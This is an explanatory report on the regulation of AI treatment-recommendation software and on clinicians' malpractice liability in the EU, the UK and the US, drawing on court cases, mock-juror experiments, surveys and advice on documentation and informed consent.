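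In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case before the EU Court of Justice, a German agency had calculated a credit score that a bank used to refuse a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a treatment recommendation might count as an automated decision if doctors nearly always followed it, even though a doctor signs the prescription.

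The analogy is clearly imperfect, because the national court in *SCHUFA* had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, while clinicians often reject AI advice or, as at Penda's clinics, follow only part of it. The patient's claim would be strongest where clinicians were most prone to automation bias. It would need evidence of how clinicians use the advice in practice, as well as of the hospital's policy on using it.

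The other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but just handing over the algorithm would not. If the company that ran the check claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

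In medicine, the second judgment would call for something close to the apixaban test, such as "with a creatinine of 1.0, the software would have recommended the full dose". The words "actually applied" come closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the FDA's guidance. A plausible explanation based on the patient's kidney function would not meet that standard if the software had relied on his age instead. However, neither case concerned medicine, and a patient would first have to show that the recommendation was an automated decision.

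### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002, based on older EU rules, while Northern Ireland largely follows the current EU ones. Software that recommends treatment for individual patients can be a medical device under both sets of rules, and neither has a general exemption for software whose reasoning the doctor can review. Some products that would need outside assessment in the EU are in Great Britain's lowest risk class, where the maker certifies its own compliance. In England, NHS safety standards also require the maker and the organisation that installs the software to keep a log of its hazards and to have a trained clinician oversee the safety work. A log could list a recommendation that departs from the local protocol as a hazard, along with the check that staff should make before accepting it.

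The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of the GDPR rule on solely automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A doctor who accepts an AI recommendation that departs from guidelines without looking at the patient or the reasons has arguably not been meaningfully involved, though that would be hard to prove from a signed prescription.

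## Liability and what the patient is told

Regulators deal mostly with software before anyone uses it on a patient. If a patient is later harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician acted reasonably in following or rejecting the software's advice.

### How courts use guidelines

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. A bad outcome isn't enough, since a reasonable choice can still turn out badly.

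*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English rules. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) clarified that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a professional consensus that is illogical or out of date. In the United States, expert witnesses usually testify about what competent doctors in the specialty do, and jurors choose between their accounts. Many states also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession.

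Guidelines are evidence of what is reasonable. According to Berz, a doctor who followed NICE guidance ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guidance itself is demonstrably flawed. A doctor who departed from an established protocol needs an explanation, and without one the court may infer negligence. Departing from a firmer recommendation probably requires a better explanation. For example, it would be hard to defend giving starch to a patient in septic shock, but much easier to defend starting vasopressin slightly early.

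"The software recommended it" is a weak explanation on its own. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), in which a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians relied on this result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

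Court cases about AI treatment recommendations are rare. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 relevant decisions on injuries involving software, some of them unrelated to medicine. Lawyers therefore have to reason mostly from general principles.

### Eight scenarios

The best-known analysis of physicians' liability for using AI is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Price, Gerke and Cohen. They imagined an AI recommending a dose of the cancer drug bevacizumab for a woman with ovarian cancer, where the standard of care is 15 mg/kg every three weeks. Their scenarios vary by whether the AI recommends the standard dose, whether its recommendation is correct, and whether the physician follows it.

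| AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, **liability** |
| Standard, wrong | Injury, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Non-standard, right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard, wrong | Injury, **liability** | Good outcome, no liability |

In both scenarios that lead to liability, the physician gave non-standard care and the patient was harmed. The AI's advice does not change the legal result.

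Suppose an AI recommends non-standard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who always follows it injures 10 patients, all of whom may have a good claim. Always rejecting it leaves 90 patients worse off, but none of them is likely to win a lawsuit because they all got standard care. A physician who worried only about lawsuits would therefore reject the advice every time. Price and colleagues concluded that under existing law the safest use of AI is to confirm what the physician already planned to do. Medical Economics (2025) quotes Sara Gerke, one of Price's two co-authors, giving the same advice six years later.

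The table assumes that only one treatment meets the standard of care, but a conditional recommendation often allows several. For example, many members of the sepsis panel use a range that includes starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, so a doctor who did this on an AI's advice could probably find experts to support her. The legal pressure to reject a departure from a guideline is strongest where the guideline's recommendation is firm.

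### How the standard could shift

The standard of care depends on what competent doctors do, so it can change if enough of them start following AI. HealthExec quotes a prediction by Price and colleagues that doctors will be able to cite AI advice as a defence for departing from standard care well before anyone is liable for rejecting that advice. The respectable minority rule helps explain why the defence would come first. Once a respectable minority of doctors follows the AI, the rule protects both them and those who keep to the older practice.

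In 2019, Michael Froomkin and colleagues argued that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better at diagnosis, and worried that doctors would then lose the skills they need to catch the machines' mistakes. Berz argues that better average performance doesn't create such a duty by itself, partly because a good average can hide harm to minority groups. In her view, doctors have a duty to use or rely on AI only if an institution has endorsed the tool and they have enough information to judge its output for the patient they are treating.

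Berz has the better argument about departures, because an AI's advice may be right far less often when it departs from a guideline than it is overall.

### What mock jurors think

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the scenarios on 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores suggesting less risk of liability.

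Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
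|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*The paper prints 60.07, but the differences it reports between groups imply 6.07.

The first two rows fit the legal analysis because every group rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The last two rows do not fit Price and colleagues' scenarios, which predict that a physician is liable for accepting harmful non-standard advice but not for rejecting non-standard advice. In 2020, participants rated accepting non-standard advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, even though the advised dose was five times the standard one. In the later samples, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

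Comparing the first and last rows shows the effect of the AI most clearly, because the patient got the standard dose in both. US adults in 2020 rated giving the standard dose 1.22 points lower when the AI had recommended a different dose. By 2023 the gap was 0.42 points. Among German physicians it was 0.24 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This conflict with the legal analysis may matter less in practice. If the physician clearly gave standard care, a US judge can end the case before a jury hears it. Most claims settle, although the likely verdict affects the settlement. Real jurors also hear experts and discuss the case with one another.

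Using the imaginary tool was also easy to defend, because the hospital used it routinely in both experiments and it had all the relevant regulatory approvals in the first. Jurors might be less forgiving of a physician who followed a chatbot, or software that had avoided FDA review. Neither experiment varied the AI's explanation, so they cannot show whether a persuasive explanation would help the physician or an obviously bad one would count against her.

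#### Missed brain bleeds

Two newer experiments concern radiologists who overlook something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when both the radiologist and the AI missed a brain bleed, half the participants sided with the patient. The share fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong.

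The second experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then got a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). About 75% found the radiologist at fault if he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if he had read it twice, once without the AI's result and once with it (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*).

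These results don't contradict Price and colleagues, because missing a visible bleed may itself fall below the standard of care. A doctor who rejects a non-standard drug dose can cite a guideline, but the radiologist has no equivalent to cite. The second experiment suggests that people care how a doctor reached a decision, since the error and injury were the same in both versions. That gives doctors a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to form their own view before looking at the AI's.

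### Recording a departure

A doctor can show how she reached a decision only if somebody recorded it. For the man in septic shock whose software recommended 10 mL/kg of fluid because of heart failure, a useful record might contain:

| Entry | Example | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and version | 2026 adult sepsis guideline: suggests at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours. Hospital protocol, with its date | A later edition may give different advice |
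| Patient facts | Weight, blood pressure, fluid given so far, and yesterday's heart scan, all with times | They show what the doctor could have known |
| Software's advice and rationale | Product and version, time, "10 mL/kg", and the full text on the screen | A language model may write something different if someone reruns it |
| Clinician's decision and reason | "Gave 10 mL/kg. Scan confirms severe heart failure; crackles in both lungs. Will reassess in 30 minutes." | It shows whether she checked the advice |

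Software could fill in the first three rows, leaving the doctor a sentence or two to write. She should not paste in the model's rationale as her own reason. If the rationale is wrong about the patient, the mistake becomes hers, and nobody can tell later whether she looked at the scan.

The doctor's reason doesn't have to match the model's. If the model's stated reason was heart failure but it recommended less fluid because of the patient's age, its explanation was unfaithful. The doctor's decision can still be sound because she confirmed the heart failure herself. To test the model's stated reason later, the hospital would need the exact inputs and the same version of the model.

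The same record is worth keeping when a doctor rejects an AI's recommendation to depart from the guidelines. Some doctors may be reluctant, since a patient's lawyer could use a note showing that the AI recommended the treatment that would have worked. But leaving the note out is also risky. Berz argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information under its control. The hospital's computer may also have logged the advice anyway.

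Patients need these records as much as doctors do. Mello and Guha found that claims about software often fail because the patient can't identify a specific defect, and that proving the software made an error isn't enough. They advise hospitals to use their contracts to get validation and auditing information from developers and to settle who pays for which errors. A hospital could also require the developer to keep old versions of the model available for testing.

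### When the oncologist and the AI disagree

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) asked US cancer doctors what they would do in such a case. They mailed a survey to a random sample of 399 doctors between November 2022 and July 2023, and 204 completed it.

One question described an FDA-approved AI that chose a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common answer, given by 36.8% of respondents, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Oncologists at academic hospitals were more likely than others to switch to the AI's choice.

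Of the oncologists surveyed, 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, compared with 56.4% for diagnosis. While 84.8% thought oncologists should be able to explain an AI model before it is used in treatment decisions, only 23.0% thought patients also needed to be able to explain it. Hantel and colleagues find it paradoxical that oncologists would leave patients to choose between recommendations from a tool that patients aren't expected to understand. In Becker's Hospital Review, Hantel says this shows that many physicians are unsure how to act.

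That may be true, but offering both options can also be ordinary good practice. A patient doesn't need to understand the model to choose between two reasonable treatments with different side effects. She does need to know what each treatment is likely to do, so the oncologist has to check the AI's recommendation before offering it. If the AI's regimen rests on a mistake about her kidney function, presenting it as one of two equal options passes the mistake on to the person least able to spot it. Her agreement would not generally excuse a doctor for offering treatment that no responsible doctor would give.

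The survey also asked who should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI. Developers were the most common answer, at 90.7%, and 47.1% of respondents included physicians. *Sampson* suggests that under current law, doctors are likely to carry more of the responsibility than many of them expect.

The survey is now three years old and measured what oncologists said they would do, so practice may look quite different.

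### What the patient needs to know

In the UK, *Montgomery* (2015) requires doctors to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant. When a doctor recommends departing from a guideline, the guideline's treatment will usually be a reasonable alternative, so the doctor should tell the patient about it whether or not software was involved.

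It is less clear whether the doctor also has to mention the AI. A patient might well consider it significant that the recommendation came from a program nobody has tested in a trial. The doctor also has a practical reason to mention it, because patients who feel inadequately informed can add a claim for breach of informed consent to a malpractice claim, according to Stanford HAI.

The statutory rights to an explanation don't specify what a doctor should say. Ankolekar suggests that the doctor explain four things: what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. More technical detail is unlikely to help. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, and too much detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor.

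For the man with pneumonia whose software recommended another day of intravenous antibiotics, the doctor might say:

"You're getting better, and the national advice is to think about changing to tablets now. A computer program that compares you with earlier patients suggests one more day on the drip. I don't know of good evidence that the extra day helps people like you, and the drip can cause an infection. I'd change to tablets and check you again tomorrow. What matters most to you?"

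This leaves out the model's inputs and how it works. It also doesn't state that the program made its recommendation *because* his CRP is 95 mg/L, since the doctor knows only that the program gave this as its reason.

Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can answer questions about them afterwards. The doctor could ask the man to describe, in his own words, his two options and the main drawback of each. If he thinks the computer has found something wrong with him, she needs to explain again.

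Patients in septic shock are often too ill to discuss their treatment, and it can't wait until they are able to. The doctor then has to decide in the patient's best interests and explain the decision later to the patient or family. The explanation is easier if she wrote down her reason at the time.
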